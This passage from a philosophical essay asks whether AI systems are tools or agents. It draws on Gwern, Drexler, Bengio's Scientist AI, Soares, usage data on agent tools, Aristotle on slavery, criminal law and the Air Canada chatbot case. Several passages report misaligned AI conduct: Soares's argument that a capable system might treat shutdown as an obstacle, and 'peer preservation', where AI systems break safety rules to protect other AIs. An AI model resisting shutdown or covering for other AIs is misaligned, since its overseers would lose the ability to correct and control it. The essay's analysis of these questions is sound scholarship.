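Two of Gwern's examples also show a weakness in Karnofsky's test. YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video a person would watch next with one that took account of the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called the change the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. Both systems only display suggestions, so both are tools by Karnofsky's test, even though the second chooses its suggestions based on how they will affect what viewers do later.

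The other example is Google Maps itself. Gwern suggests that it might be a "secret agent", because Google probably runs constant experiments on its users, collects data from the phones of drivers who follow its directions, and wants more use and more advertising revenue. Whether it is an agent depends on what "Google Maps" refers to. The program that finds one driver's route doesn't pursue advertising revenue, but the larger system of program, company and drivers does, and people at Google chose that goal.

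### Whether acting makes AI more intelligent

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from and what to compute. Suppose a system has to find a material's melting point, which is somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If it can choose which temperatures to test, it can try 500 degrees, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Ten tests narrow the range to less than one degree. A system that learns from tests at random temperatures would need a thousand or more for similar precision.

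AlphaGo, for example, first reached professional level at Go by learning to predict the moves in human games. It then surpassed every human player by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never came up in those games.

Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can limit itself to communicating and then does exactly what a tool does. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help and a long enough future to benefit from exploring. Gwern admits that someone could accept the proof and still think the two equally intelligent. The proof also compares the best possible systems, whereas companies must pick from those they can afford. Gwern concedes that systems that make more of these choices are harder to build and can take far more computing power to train.

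The bigger problem is that Gwern's list of actions includes choices that don't have to change anything outside the computer, such as which part of an image to examine, how long to keep computing and which examples to train on. A program could make all these choices and then display its answer for a person to consider, so Karnofsky would still call it a tool. AlphaGo's games against itself were simulations, and the trained program could simply recommend moves.

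The argument supports action in the world only where nobody can simulate the task well and existing records are inadequate, as when a robot arm learns to grip unfamiliar objects. Even then, a tool could propose each experiment and people could run it. This would be slower, and how much the delay matters depends on what would be lost by waiting, as in the economic argument.

### Services and Scientist AI

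K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) instead describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which does a limited job with limited resources. To design a bridge, for example, one service might propose shapes, another calculate loads and a third estimate costs, while people decide what to build. Developing new services is itself a service, so AI could help improve AI without any single system improving itself for its own purposes. In Gwern's summary, Drexler expects narrow tools to win economically despite the advantages of agency.

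Drexler's picture requires that dividing work among specialised services has few disadvantages compared with giving it to one general system. In a passage that Gwern quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that special-purpose software could cover every task, because the economy contains too many and they keep changing. Drexler can reply that new services will appear as new tasks do. Present systems fit his picture only partly. Companies use one general model for many kinds of work instead of separate narrow tools, but they usually give it a limited assignment each time. A chain of services can also act as an agent even if none of its parts does, for instance if one makes a plan, another carries it out and a third corrects the errors.

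Drexler forecasts that tools will prevail over agents. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) fear the opposite, and in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* they recommend building a tool called Scientist AI. One part of it would generate theories to explain the data, and the other would use the theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. Scientist AI would explain the world without trying to change it. Bengio and colleagues think that agency comes in degrees and depends on a system's intelligence, the range of actions open to it, and how directed it is towards goals. They want Scientist AI to be intelligent but not directed towards goals.

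They also try to deal with predictions that change what happens. An election forecast could influence the vote, so a system might affect events merely by answering questions. They propose asking what would happen in an imagined world where the Scientist AI doesn't exist, or has no effect on anything else. This avoids the problem with the report to the patient, because giving an answer can't make it true.

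Scientist AI could help researchers, contribute to the design of safer AI, or check the actions that other AI agents propose. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could easily make it into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal, doing that, reporting the result and asking again. This is essentially the loop that turns a language model into an AI agent. Preventing such use would take technical safeguards, security and law. Bengio and colleagues also say that competition between companies and between countries selects for more agentic AI. They agree with Gwern that this pressure exists but disagree that people should give in to it.

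*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), from Bengio's organisation LawZero and several universities, makes the proposal more precise. It argues formally that a suitably trained predictor can forecast what agents will do without choosing its own outputs to achieve goals. The main worry is that a system trained with rewards for what happens after it answers may acquire goals that nobody specified. The argument covers only goals that arise inside the predictor, and people could still use the predictor as part of a system that acts.

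*AI Safety* (2026) describes a case where an AI agent proposes to install a software patch and the predictor estimates the consequences. If the design works, the predictor will be a good example of an intelligent tool. It wouldn't stop people from building agents, and in this case it would help them do so more safely.

### Whether long tasks bring wanting with them

Even a system built only to be useful might acquire goals as it became more capable. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (November 2023), Nate Soares of MIRI noted that AI was bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing, and didn't seem to want much. He argued that these were more or less the same fact, because things go wrong during a long task, and a system that completes it has to keep returning to its target whatever gets in the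 way.

Soares uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, which has nothing to do with feelings. Nobody says a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start talking about its goals.

Under this definition, it is nearly a tautology that success at long tasks requires thin agency, as Soares half admits. His further claim, that the target may not be the one the developers intended, has more serious consequences. Humans evolved to want good food and admiring friends because those desires used to lead to more descendants, but people with the same desires now use birth control. An AI system could similarly learn to pursue something that was correlated with success in training. If it had also become good at overcoming obstacles, it might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

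People who discussed the post objected that a system can be good at working out how to achieve X without wanting X. One test is to ask it how to achieve Y instead. If it works just as hard at Y, it has a general skill in reaching targets and no attachment to either. One participant replied that a system which wants whatever its prompt tells it to want still wants something. That is true in Soares's sense, but a system whose target changes with its instructions can still be a tool by role. A target that persisted across assignments, against users' instructions, would look much more like a goal of the system's own.

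Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, asked Soares for a falsifiable prediction and offered one of his own. He gave a 70 per cent chance that, by 1 December 2025, AI could write novels at least as good as those in a typical American bookshop. AI would meet this standard if blinded human raters, or AI raters that mostly agreed with humans, preferred its novel to a randomly chosen one at least half the time. If AI could do this, Turner was 85 per cent confident that a system about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it, which put the chance of both at about 60 per cent.

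The date passed a year ago, but the dispute continues. Blind ratings could settle the part about novels. Nobody can score the rest without a measure of how tool-like a system is, and Turner admitted having no measure that Soares would accept. Another participant thought the disagreement was almost entirely about how to define "tool-like".

Some later evidence bears on Soares's argument. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* tested models with simple exercises meant to measure traits such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability exercise correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-Bench, a test of programming ability. Soares would expect this, but the results are preliminary, and more capable models tend to score higher on most tests. The correlation also doesn't show whether any model keeps the same target from one task to another.

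By November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a week, according to METR's measurements. AI agents now find ways around obstacles, as Soares expected, but they usually do so to complete whatever task the user has given them, which is closer to what Turner expected. One exception mentioned in *AI Safety* is "peer preservation", in which AI systems break safety rules to protect other AIs, although this doesn't seem to help with the user's task. The paper suggests that models may pick up such tendencies by imitating human writing. If so, the unwanted goal comes from imitation rather than from the demands of long tasks.

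### The 2012 prediction in 2026

Karnofsky's prediction looked quite good at first. In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, a forum post called *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* invited readers to judge it. One reader credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning in the end because people were turning it into agents as fast as they could. Another was tempted to call it a draw, since AI had become more general than supporters of tool AI expected but remained extremely non-agentic.

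The best numbers on what happened next come from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), which studies tools in the engineers' sense, the software that AI agents operate. Merlin Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, searched two large online collections for programs that use the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Removing false matches left 19,388 programs containing 177,436 tools, dating from November 2024 to February 2026.

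A language model then sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. As a check, fourteen experts each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time. Stein estimated use from monthly download figures for the 3,854 programs that had them.

| Type of tool | What it lets an agent do | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Find and read data | 51% | 32% |
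| Reasoning | Analyse data or ideas | 13% | 3% |
| Action | Change something outside itself | 36% | 65% |

Over the 16 months, action tools' share of downloads rose from 27 to 65 per cent. Among tools from registered companies, it rose from 21 to 71 per cent. Much of the growth came from general tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

People don't always use what they download, though, and the method assumes that everyone who installs a program uses every tool in it. Programs for software development and other computing work account for 90 per cent of the downloads, so the figures mostly describe programmers. The study also includes only software made for agents, so it can't show how often people use agents compared with chatbots that only give advice.

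An action tool may still need permission to act. Stein cites a survey in which 68 per cent of those deploying agents limited them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

Karnofsky was right that tool AI was possible. A chatbot can draft a contract or plan a journey and leave the user to act on the result. He was also largely right that developers could separate calculating from executing, because a model's output does nothing until the surrounding software carries it out, and that software can require a person's approval first. But the separation gives people less insight than he hoped. He imagined a list of options with a score for each, whereas a language model produces text that may not reveal the reasons for its recommendations.

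His prediction about the default has been less accurate. Among programmers, at least, demand has moved from software that informs agents to software that lets them act. This fits Gwern's economic argument, and so does the concentration in programming, where an automated test can often replace a slow human check. Stein found few tools for high-stakes work outside finance, and those usually handled the less risky parts. Medical tools, for example, processed images but didn't authorise prescriptions. High stakes don't always hold people back, though. In finance, the number of published programs that let agents make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. These figures don't test the claim that acting makes AI more intelligent, because they concern what agents do and not how they learn.

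They also don't show that AI has stopped being a tool in every sense. When a company connects a chatbot to its payment system, the chatbot becomes an agent by Karnofsky's definition, because it now makes the payments it used to only display. But if it pays the bills the company tells it to pay, it still serves the company's ends, as it did when it only listed them. The trend towards action therefore counts against claim 4, that AI systems are tools, only if claim 3 is true and nothing that acts towards a goal can be somebody else's tool.

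## Whether an agent can also be a tool

A single agent that was also a tool would refute claim 3, that no tool is an agent. The obvious candidates are living beings rather than machines. People have used animals and each other as instruments for thousands of years, and Aristotle tried to explain how this could be possible and even just.

### Aristotle's living tools

The first book of Aristotle's *Politics*, written around 350 BC, divides instruments into lifeless and living ones. For a ship's pilot, the rudder is a lifeless instrument and the lookout is a living one, because Aristotle counts an assistant in any craft as a kind of instrument. He then imagines instruments that work by themselves, "obeying or anticipating the will of others", like the self-moving tripods of the god Hephaestus. He says that if a shuttle could weave and a plectrum could play the lyre without a hand to guide them,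 master craftsmen would not need assistants and masters would not need slaves.

Aristotle would still call a shuttle that weaves by itself an instrument, so in his view a tool can work on its own. Dron and Hickey have a narrower idea of a tool. They argue that generative AI isn't one because it does the work by itself. Aristotle also counts servants as instruments, and he ranks them above all others because they use the others, as a weaver's assistant works the shuttle. An AI agent that operates a web browser similarly uses another instrument.

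Unlike a shuttle, a slave plainly has a mind, so Aristotle has to say what kind of mind an instrument could have. He claims that some people are slaves by nature, who lack the capacity to deliberate and can follow reason but don't have it. Other animals can't even follow it. He then raises a puzzle about virtue. If slaves can be brave and just, how do they differ from free people? But slaves are human and share in reason, so it seems absurd to say that they can't have these virtues. He concludes that they have just enough virtue to keep cowardice or lack of self-control from spoiling their work.

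It is also hard to see how anyone could follow reason without having any. Heath (2008), in *Aristotle on natural slavery*, argues that Aristotle can't have meant that natural slaves are generally unable to reason. Aristotle thought that non-Greeks were natural slaves, yet he credited the Egyptians with inventing mathematics and the Babylonians with good astronomy, and he knew that the Persians had managed the logistics of invading Greece. Heath therefore proposes a narrower defect. The natural slave can work out how to make a pot or move an army, and can recognise that some actions are noble, but can't weigh everything that matters in deciding how to live. Heath compares this to someone who is bad at puzzles about rotated shapes, and who may be unable to find the answer but understands it when another person points it out.

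On this reading, the natural slave is close to what people now mean by an intelligent tool, something very good at working out means but dependent on someone else for the ends.

Aristotle's theory of natural slavery fails, first, because there are no natural slaves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Political Theory* (1998) points out, he gives no evidence that anyone lacks the capacity to deliberate. He admits that slaves often have the bodies of free men and that nobody can see the quality of a soul, so an owner couldn't check whether a slave was a natural one. Ober and Tasioulas suggest that Aristotle convinced himself natural slaves existed because he needed workers whom servitude wouldn't harm. He believed that working under somebody else's direction stunted a person's virtue, but that a community couldn't live well unless somebody did such work.

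Even if some people couldn't direct their own lives, Aristotle's conclusion that they should be slaves wouldn't follow. They would need help, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why a master should rule them mainly for his own benefit. Aristotle thought a father should rule his children for their sake, even though children can't deliberate well either.

Aristotle comes close to seeing the difficulty in *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he calls the slave a living tool and says that nobody can be friends with a slave as a slave, any more than with an ox. But he allows friendship with the same individual as a human being, because any human being can share in a system of law and be a party to an agreement. Ober's abstract for an Oxford lecture, *Ethics in AI with Aristotle*, lists "Can my instrument be my friend?" among the questions that slavery raised for the Greeks and that intelligent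 machines might raise again.

The Greeks' practice of slavery matters more to claim 3 than Aristotle's justification of it. Some enslaved people were bankers and government officials, according to Ober, and nobody could readily tell them from free people. They were agents in the fullest sense, with goals of their own that they could question, and their owners used them as instruments. So some agents have been tools, at least by role, where a tool by role is anything people use for ends that someone else has set. Saying that an enslaved weaver was never really a tool, because no person can be one, would misdescribe what the owner did, though it may seem more respectful. Using a person in that way was a large part of the wrong.

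### Oxen, watchdogs and couriers

In *De Re Rustica*, a Roman farming manual, Varro reports a division of farm equipment into articulate instruments (slaves), inarticulate instruments (draught animals) and mute instruments (such as wagons and baskets).

The practical advice that follows shows how differently a farmer has to handle them. A basket only needs a place in the barn. A young ox learns to pull by working beside an older one. Slaves who serve as foremen work more cheerfully if the owner offers them rewards, and Varro recommends asking good workers how they think a job should be done, so that they feel less looked down on. The rewards work because the foremen have goals of their own, and asking workers for their opinions makes sense only because they can form them.

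Varro also wants a few fierce watchdogs, trained to sleep by day and keep watch at night. A watchdog has thin agency, since it picks out strangers and drives them away, and some of its goals, such as getting food and avoiding pain, are its own. It protects the farmer's harvest without knowing anything about harvests. Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey an order that would take their owner into traffic, and this disobedience is part of what makes the dogs useful. A tool therefore doesn't have to do everything its user says, and a chatbot that occasionally refuses a request may still be one.

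Dogs probably can't question their goals, so they refute claim 3 only for the less demanding kinds of agency. Criminal law offers cases that involve people. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, someone who commits a crime through another person is as guilty as if they had committed it themselves. In the 1840 English case *Michael*, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a vial of poison and said it was medicine. The nurse didn't give it to the baby, but the nurse's five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby the poison.

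The Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency*, part of a guide to Australia's federal criminal code, explains that the law attributes the boy's act to the mother, which makes her guilty of murder. Under the code, the person behind the crime must have the state of mind that the offence requires, and must bring about conduct that would have been an offence if they had engaged in it themselves. Williams (1992), in *Innocent Agency and Causation*, stresses that such a person is the perpetrator. The mother can't be an accessory to the boy's crime, because he hasn't committed one.

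The guide describes the offender as using another person "as their instrument", and that person can be a capable adult. Suppose a drug importer hides a package in an unwitting courier's suitcase. Booking a flight, packing, and answering questions at customs all take planning, but the courier who does them is the importer's instrument throughout.

A defender of claim 3 could argue that nobody is ever both an agent and a tool in the same act, by separating two things the courier does. The courier is an agent and nobody's tool in taking a suitcase to Australia, but a tool and not an agent in importing the drugs, because the courier doesn't know about them.

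That is a reasonable reply to the courier case, but it doesn't cover people who act under threat. The guide applies the doctrine to someone who threatens another person into fetching goods from a storeroom, and that person may know exactly what they are doing and why. According to the guide, the prosecution doesn't have to prove the agent innocent, but it does have to prove that the defendant caused the agent's conduct. A passenger who secretly spikes a driver's drink causes the driver's offence, while one who plies the driver with drinks only helps the driver commit it. So the law seems less ready to treat people as instruments when they have made a free and informed choice, though the guide concedes that the boundary is obscure.

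The doctrine also bears on the worry that companies will blame the "agents" they sell. The mother in *Michael* did not escape guilt by acting through an agent. The Australian code refers only to using another person, but the reasoning would also apply to somebody who deliberately used an AI agent to commit fraud. That person would be no less guilty if the system turned out to be an agent in some demanding sense. The doctrine helps less with accidents, where nobody intended the harm.

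### Using people and merely using them

Most uses of other people are harmless. Immanuel Kant's Formula of Humanity forbids treating people "merely as a means", but it doesn't forbid treating them as means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* gives the example of a passenger who uses a bus driver to get across town. On one account it discusses, using someone means doing something to or with them for a purpose and intending their presence or participation to contribute to that purpose. An usher who pushes a spectator aside to save a falling child isn't using the spectator, because the spectator is only in the way.

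Kant's example of merely using someone is a borrower who promises to repay a loan but doesn't intend to. The lender, Kant says, "cannot possibly agree" to this. One suggestion is that the lender can't agree because the lie prevents them from choosing whether to contribute to the borrower's real aim. But lost hikers who secretly follow a stranger down a mountain because they are too embarrassed to ask for help could also deprive the stranger of that choice, and it seems harsh to say that they treat the stranger merely as a means. Fahmy, in *Never Merely as a Means*, proposes instead that to merely use people is to use them in a way that violates a duty to them.

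Fahmy's proposal is about people, but it implies that somebody could merely use an AI system only if people had duties to it. Nobody can merely use a hammer in this sense, because nobody owes a hammer anything. An AI system's usefulness has no bearing on whether people have duties to it.

Kant's distinction resembles the one between a tool by role and a mere tool, but treating someone merely as a means is a way of behaving, while being a mere tool depends on what a thing is. Slave-owners treated people merely as means, but this did not turn those people into mere tools. They still had goals and moral standing, which is why the treatment wronged them.

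Claim 3 is true only if "tool" means a mere tool and "agent" means a thick agent. If "tool" means a tool by role, the claim is false, because watchdogs and enslaved people are agents and others have used them for ends that weren't their own. If "tool" means a mere tool, the claim still fails for thin agents. A chess program is a thin agent, yet hardly anyone thinks it can be wronged.

### Dennett's case for intelligent tools

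Dennett (2019) defended that strict combination in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*. He starts from a remark by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that machines are helpless by themselves but people may use them to control other people. He concludes that "we're making tools, not colleagues", and that the great danger is failing to appreciate the difference.

Dennett says that the AI of 2019 depends on human intelligence, because it extracts patterns from whatever people have produced. It can't yet reflect on its own thinking and goals. He considers it helpless because it isn't an agent at all, rather than because it is an agent under restraint. For Dennett, an agent has what Kant called the capacity to be moved by reasons that others present to it. He thought that a machine with this capacity was possible in principle, but that IBM's quiz-playing Watson was at best like one specialised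 part of a brain.

Dennett argues that people shouldn't build artificial conscious agents, since there are already plenty of natural ones. He writes that "we need intelligent tools", which have no rights and shouldn't have feelings that a clumsy user could hurt. He thinks people will find it almost impossible not to credit machines with humanlike thought, so he wants society to condemn humanlike touches as false advertising. He also wants operators of powerful systems to need a licence, as pharmacists and crane operators do, and to earn it by finding a system's weaknesses.

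Dennett supports this with a challenge he once set his students at Tufts University to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. The robot would have to deserve the status of a morally responsible agent, which is harder than understanding the clauses. Dennett thinks it would be too invulnerable to make a credible promise. Locking it up would barely inconvenience it, and dismantling it wouldn't kill it if its software survived. He compares it to people with weekly backups, who could dive off a high bridge on Saturday for the thrill, knowing that Friday night's copy would be running again on Sunday.

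But a promise can be credible if the promiser has something other than life or freedom to lose. Nobody can imprison a company, yet companies sign binding contracts, because they have money and a reputation at stake. A robot that needed money for its own projects would be in a similar position. Dennett could answer that a company's losses ultimately fall on people. He also considers giving the robot something to lose, such as an artificial urge to wander, but doubts that designers could reliably stop a cunning robot from disabling the urge. If he is right, the robot couldn't be a responsible party to a contract. But it could still have goals of its own, like small children, who Dennett points out can't sign binding contracts either.

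Dennett denies that AI systems are agents, but he also invented the intentional stance, which lets us say that a chess program wants to protect its queen. These positions are consistent if he has two standards. A system has beliefs and desires if it passes the test of the intentional stance, but an agent in the 2019 sense must also respond to reasons and be able to think about its goals. A chess program wants to win by the first standard, but giving it reasons not to win would not change what it wants. Dennett can therefore call it both an intentional system and a tool, which amounts to rejecting claim 3 for thin agency and accepting it for thick agency.

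But Dennett judges whether something has beliefs by whether the intentional stance works on it, so it would be strange for him to judge responsiveness to reasons differently. If a system changed its plans when given a good argument and held firm against a bad one, he would have little ground for denying that it responded to reasons. His claim that AI systems aren't agents therefore depends on how they behave, and their behavior has changed greatly since Watson. A programmer can tell a coding agent why its plan is a mistake, and it will often produce a better one. Chatbots sometimes give in to bad arguments, so this responsiveness is inconsistent, but Watson showed nothing like it.

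These changes don't refute Dennett's recommendation, because he wrote that keeping AI systems from becoming agents would "take some doing".

### What Ober and Tasioulas would forbid

Ober and Tasioulas quote Dennett's slogan about tools and colleagues with approval, and add that AI systems aren't friends, lovers or fellow citizens either. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human reason includes the ability to stand back from a goal and ask whether it is worth pursuing, and what one may do to achieve it.
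2. It is wrong to use a being with reason of this kind as a tool, as the failure of Aristotle's defence of slavery shows.
3. So if people built a machine with human-level reason, they could not morally use it as a tool.
4. Present AI systems, and those likely to follow soon, don't have reason of this kind.
5. So people may use present systems as tools, and should use them to help human beings flourish.

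They also conclude that people shouldn't try to build the rational machine in the first place.

The claim that people may use present AI systems as tools needs a further premise. Even if it is wrong to use rational beings as tools, people aren't free to treat everything else as they please. A dog can't ask whether guarding a barn is worthwhile, but some ways of treating it are still wrong. Ober and Tasioulas accept that people have duties to non-human beings, so they need to add that present AI systems feel nothing, or have no interests for some other reason. They do say that human intelligence is conscious and artificial intelligence so far isn't, but they base their argument mainly on the capacity to reason.

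The people Aristotle called natural slaves had the same human nature as their masters. Ober and Tasioulas hold that ethics depends on human nature, and they think a machine with general intelligence probably wouldn't share that nature, so it would be very hard to say what was good for it. If they are right, the wrongness of slavery can't by itself prove that using the machine would be wrong. It is still a strong reason for caution. Aristotle misjudged people he could talk to every day, and he wanted to believe that they existed to serve. The owners of a rational machine would have the same motive, and they would understand the machine less well than Aristotle understood slaves.

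Even if the whole argument succeeds, it limits what people may treat as a tool, not what can be one. Ober and Tasioulas say that using a rational machine as a tool would be immoral "even if we retained the power to do so", which allows that people might have that power. The paper therefore doesn't support a general version of claim 3. Its moral warning makes sense only if that version is false, because there would be no need to forbid using a rational machine as a tool if nothing rational could be one.

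The premise about what AI lacks has held up only partly since June 2024. Ober and Tasioulas restricted it to existing systems and the near future. They wrote that language models lack anything approaching common sense and make spectacular errors that no normal person would make. Models still make strange errors, but systems that can complete a week's worth of skilled work must have something that serves much of the purpose of common sense. They also wrote that the models don't share a world with us. Coding agents can at least check their code by running it, though this gives them access to only a small part of the world.

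The argument depends most on the claim that AI reasons only about means. A chatbot in 2026 will usually refuse to help someone plan a poisoning and will explain why the plan is wrong, which at least looks like judging an end. Whether it is really judging depends on whether the system endorses the principles its developers trained into it or merely produces the answers they rewarded, and nobody has a decisive test for this. The claim fits ordinary assignments better, since AI agents usually carry them out without questioning whether they are worth doing.

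The paper's remaining point is about virtue, and better performance doesn't affect it. Ober and Tasioulas quote Nigel Shadbolt and Roger Hampson, who say that a soldier who defuses a bomb has courage but a robot doesn't, because the robot feels no pain and doesn't fear death. The case for using AI systems as tools now depends less on their incompetence and more on their lack of feelings and ends of their own. This case is harder to check, because incompetence is visible in a system's work, but a lack of feelings may not be.

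### Willing servants

Some philosophers would permit using even a rational machine. Steve Petersen, in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007), argues that it could be permissible to design robots that have humanlike intelligence and want to serve. If a robot enjoyed doing laundry as much as some people enjoy gardening, its owner wouldn't frustrate any of its desires by giving it laundry to do.

The natural objection is that it would be monstrous to engineer a human being who enjoyed servitude. Petersen replies that few ethical theories can easily explain why even that would be wrong, and that the available explanations don't apply to robots. For instance, the engineering might be wrong because it diverts a human being from the kind of life that suits human nature, but a robot has no such nature.

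Aristotle also claimed that natural slaves and their masters had a common interest. He was wrong about the people around him, but a designer might be able to make it true of a robot. If the robot can question its goals, it may one day want to stop doing laundry, and an owner who forced it to continue would be doing what slave-owners did. If its designers made sure that it could never question them, it lacks part of thick agency, and they have deliberately withheld an ability that matters a great deal to people. Petersen's case is strongest for a servant that is free to stop and doesn't want to, but such a servant is closer to a contented employee than to a tool.

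*Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, argues that robots should be servants that people own, and that they should not be persons. Bryson holds people responsible for what a robot does because they determine its goals, either directly or through its design. In Bryson's view, treating robots as persons would take time and concern away from human beings and let makers and owners avoid blame, so designers should avoid building robots that anyone would have obligations to. These servants would still need thin agency to do their work, so Bryson's position also does not support a general version of claim 3.

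In *Tool or Tyrant*, a speech replying to Ober and Tasioulas, McCord agrees that AI is an intelligent tool. McCord, who chairs the Cosmos Institute, worries that people will forget this now that their tools seem to talk, think and create, and will become passively dependent on them. Some people already believe that intelligent machines are conscious and deserve rights, which McCord sees as one sign of the problem.

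These are good reasons not to build a machine with interests, and not to pretend that a machine has them when it doesn't. But if a system could suffer, its suffering would be no less real because people might harm themselves by recognising it. Bryson's policy works only if designers know which features would give a machine a claim on people, and can leave them out. Experts don't agree on what those features are, and developers train language models instead of specifying their abilities one by one. A company could follow Bryson's advice in good faith and still own something it had no right to use as it pleased.

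## What people mean when they call AI "just a tool"

Hickey and Engen deny that AI fits the definition of a tool, but people who call it "just a tool" are seldom thinking about definitions. They usually want to make a further point, and it may be any of four:

- AI has no mind. It doesn't understand, feel or want anything.
- The user is responsible for what AI does.
- AI is under control, so nobody needs to fear it.
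- People ought to keep AI as a tool.

These four claims are independent. For example, a landmine has no mind, but nobody controls it once it is in the ground, while a handler can control a police dog even though the dog has a mind. Speakers who add "just" deny that AI is anything more than a tool, but they don't specify what more it might have been, so listeners can take them to mean any of the four claims.

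### Tools and persons

In an address to scientists on 30 October 2026 (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*), Pope Leo XIV said that machines are tools and not persons. He took his reasons from *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), his encyclical on AI, where he wrote that AI systems have no body, feel no joy or pain, don't mature through relationships and don't know from the inside what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean.

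He then objected to proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personality. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* quotes him in English as warning of "obscuring human responsibility and leaving those who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity".

An AI system's lack of a mind doesn't settle whether it can have legal personality, because companies have it without having a body or feeling pain. The worry about responsibility is more relevant. A court can order a company to pay damages out of its own money. If an AI system owned nothing, a victim who sued it would get no money from it, and whoever deployed it could avoid paying. A legislature could require such systems to carry insurance, which would compensate victims, but the people who made the bad decision might still escape blame.

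Leo contrasted tools with persons, not with agents. Stuart Russell, one of the scientists at the meeting, defines an agent in his textbook as anything that senses and acts. Leo could accept that definition without changing his view, since it makes a thermostat an agent and nobody thinks a thermostat is a person.

### The human at the helm

Margaryan is more concerned with who is in charge, and distinguishes three ways of describing AI: as a competitor that displaces people, as a collaborator that works beside them, and as a tool with a human "at the helm". Harari's claim that AI is an agent fits the competitor description. Margaryan rejects the collaborator description because collaboration requires partners of similar status, with comparable abilities to act intentionally and bear responsibility. When AI is a tool, the person chooses the outcome and uses AI to reach it.

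But the same system can be both a competitor and a tool. Aristotle's self-moving shuttle would have put the weaver's assistants out of work, and it would still have been the weaver's instrument. Likewise, AI can compete with an employee for a job while serving the employer as a tool. AI could also fail Margaryan's test for a collaborator and still have some agency. A sheepdog doesn't have a status similar to the shepherd's, but it works with the shepherd and has some agency.

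Margaryan doesn't assume that a tool is under control. Margaryan thinks people who accept that AI is a tool must still take care not to depend on it too much, because dependence can weaken their autonomy and affect their relationships. Margaryan also cites J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 paper on "man-computer symbiosis". Licklider wanted people to set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work, but admitted that people might end up serving the machines.

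Leo said in September that AI should remain a tool for humans and not displace or destroy humanity, according to Fortune's *Pope Leo warns humanity risks losing itself in a 'paradise of machines'* (2026). This recommendation makes sense only if AI could stop being a tool. If AI were a tool simply because it has no body and feels no pain, keeping it one would take no effort. Leo must have meant the role people give AI, whereas in October he was talking about what AI is. Both statements can be true, but the October one doesn't ensure that people will follow the September one.

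### Who answers for a tool

Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the kernel at the core of the Linux operating system, calls AI "a tool, just like other tools we use" in a statement quoted by Simon Willison (2026). According to Virtualization Review's *Linus Torvalds Says Linux Kernel Is Not an Anti-AI Project* (2026), contributors to the kernel may use AI, but a human contributor must review the code and take full responsibility for it, and an AI agent can't add the legally significant "Signed-off-by" tag.

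This rule is sensible, but it doesn't depend on AI being a tool, because a contributor who signed off on a colleague's code would also be responsible for it.

People often add a point about responsibility to the phrase, as in "AI is just a tool, it matters how you use it". In *Stop saying that AI is just a tool*, Elavsky (2025) agrees that AI is a tool and that its use matters, but objects to the suggestion that only its use matters. Careful drivers still burn fuel, and cars have made American cities hard to walk in. Even a hammer is made from wood and iron, which creates a need for laws about forests, mines and the treatment of workers. Design also affects what users do. A chair makes people sit still and face forward, and Elavsky thinks AI is designed to make people rely on it.

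The argument succeeds against anyone who holds the user solely responsible, but the user can still be to blame. A bad driver is responsible for a crash, whatever cars have done to cities. The argument also applies to every tool, so it gives no reason to think AI is something other than a tool. Leo likewise considers AI a tool and takes a broad view of responsibility. In *Magnifica Humanitas* he denies that any technology is neutral, because the people who design, fund, regulate and use it all help to shape it.

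It can also be unclear who the user is. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Moffatt flew, then applied in time. Air Canada refused because it didn't allow applications after travel, a rule stated on a page the chatbot had linked to.

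The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, where Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. The quoted words are Rivers's interpretation of the argument, though people often attribute that claim to the airline.

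Rivers held that the chatbot was just a part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The airline owed its customer a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money. Air Canada said the correct information was elsewhere on the site, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. The airline had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

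Calling the chatbot a tool doesn't settle who was responsible for its bad answer, even if whoever uses a tool is responsible for what it does. Moffatt used the chatbot by typing to it, and Air Canada used it to deal with customers. Treating Moffatt as the user would make Moffatt responsible for trusting the answer, which is the opposite of what Rivers decided. Rivers chose between the two by asking who owed a duty to whom.

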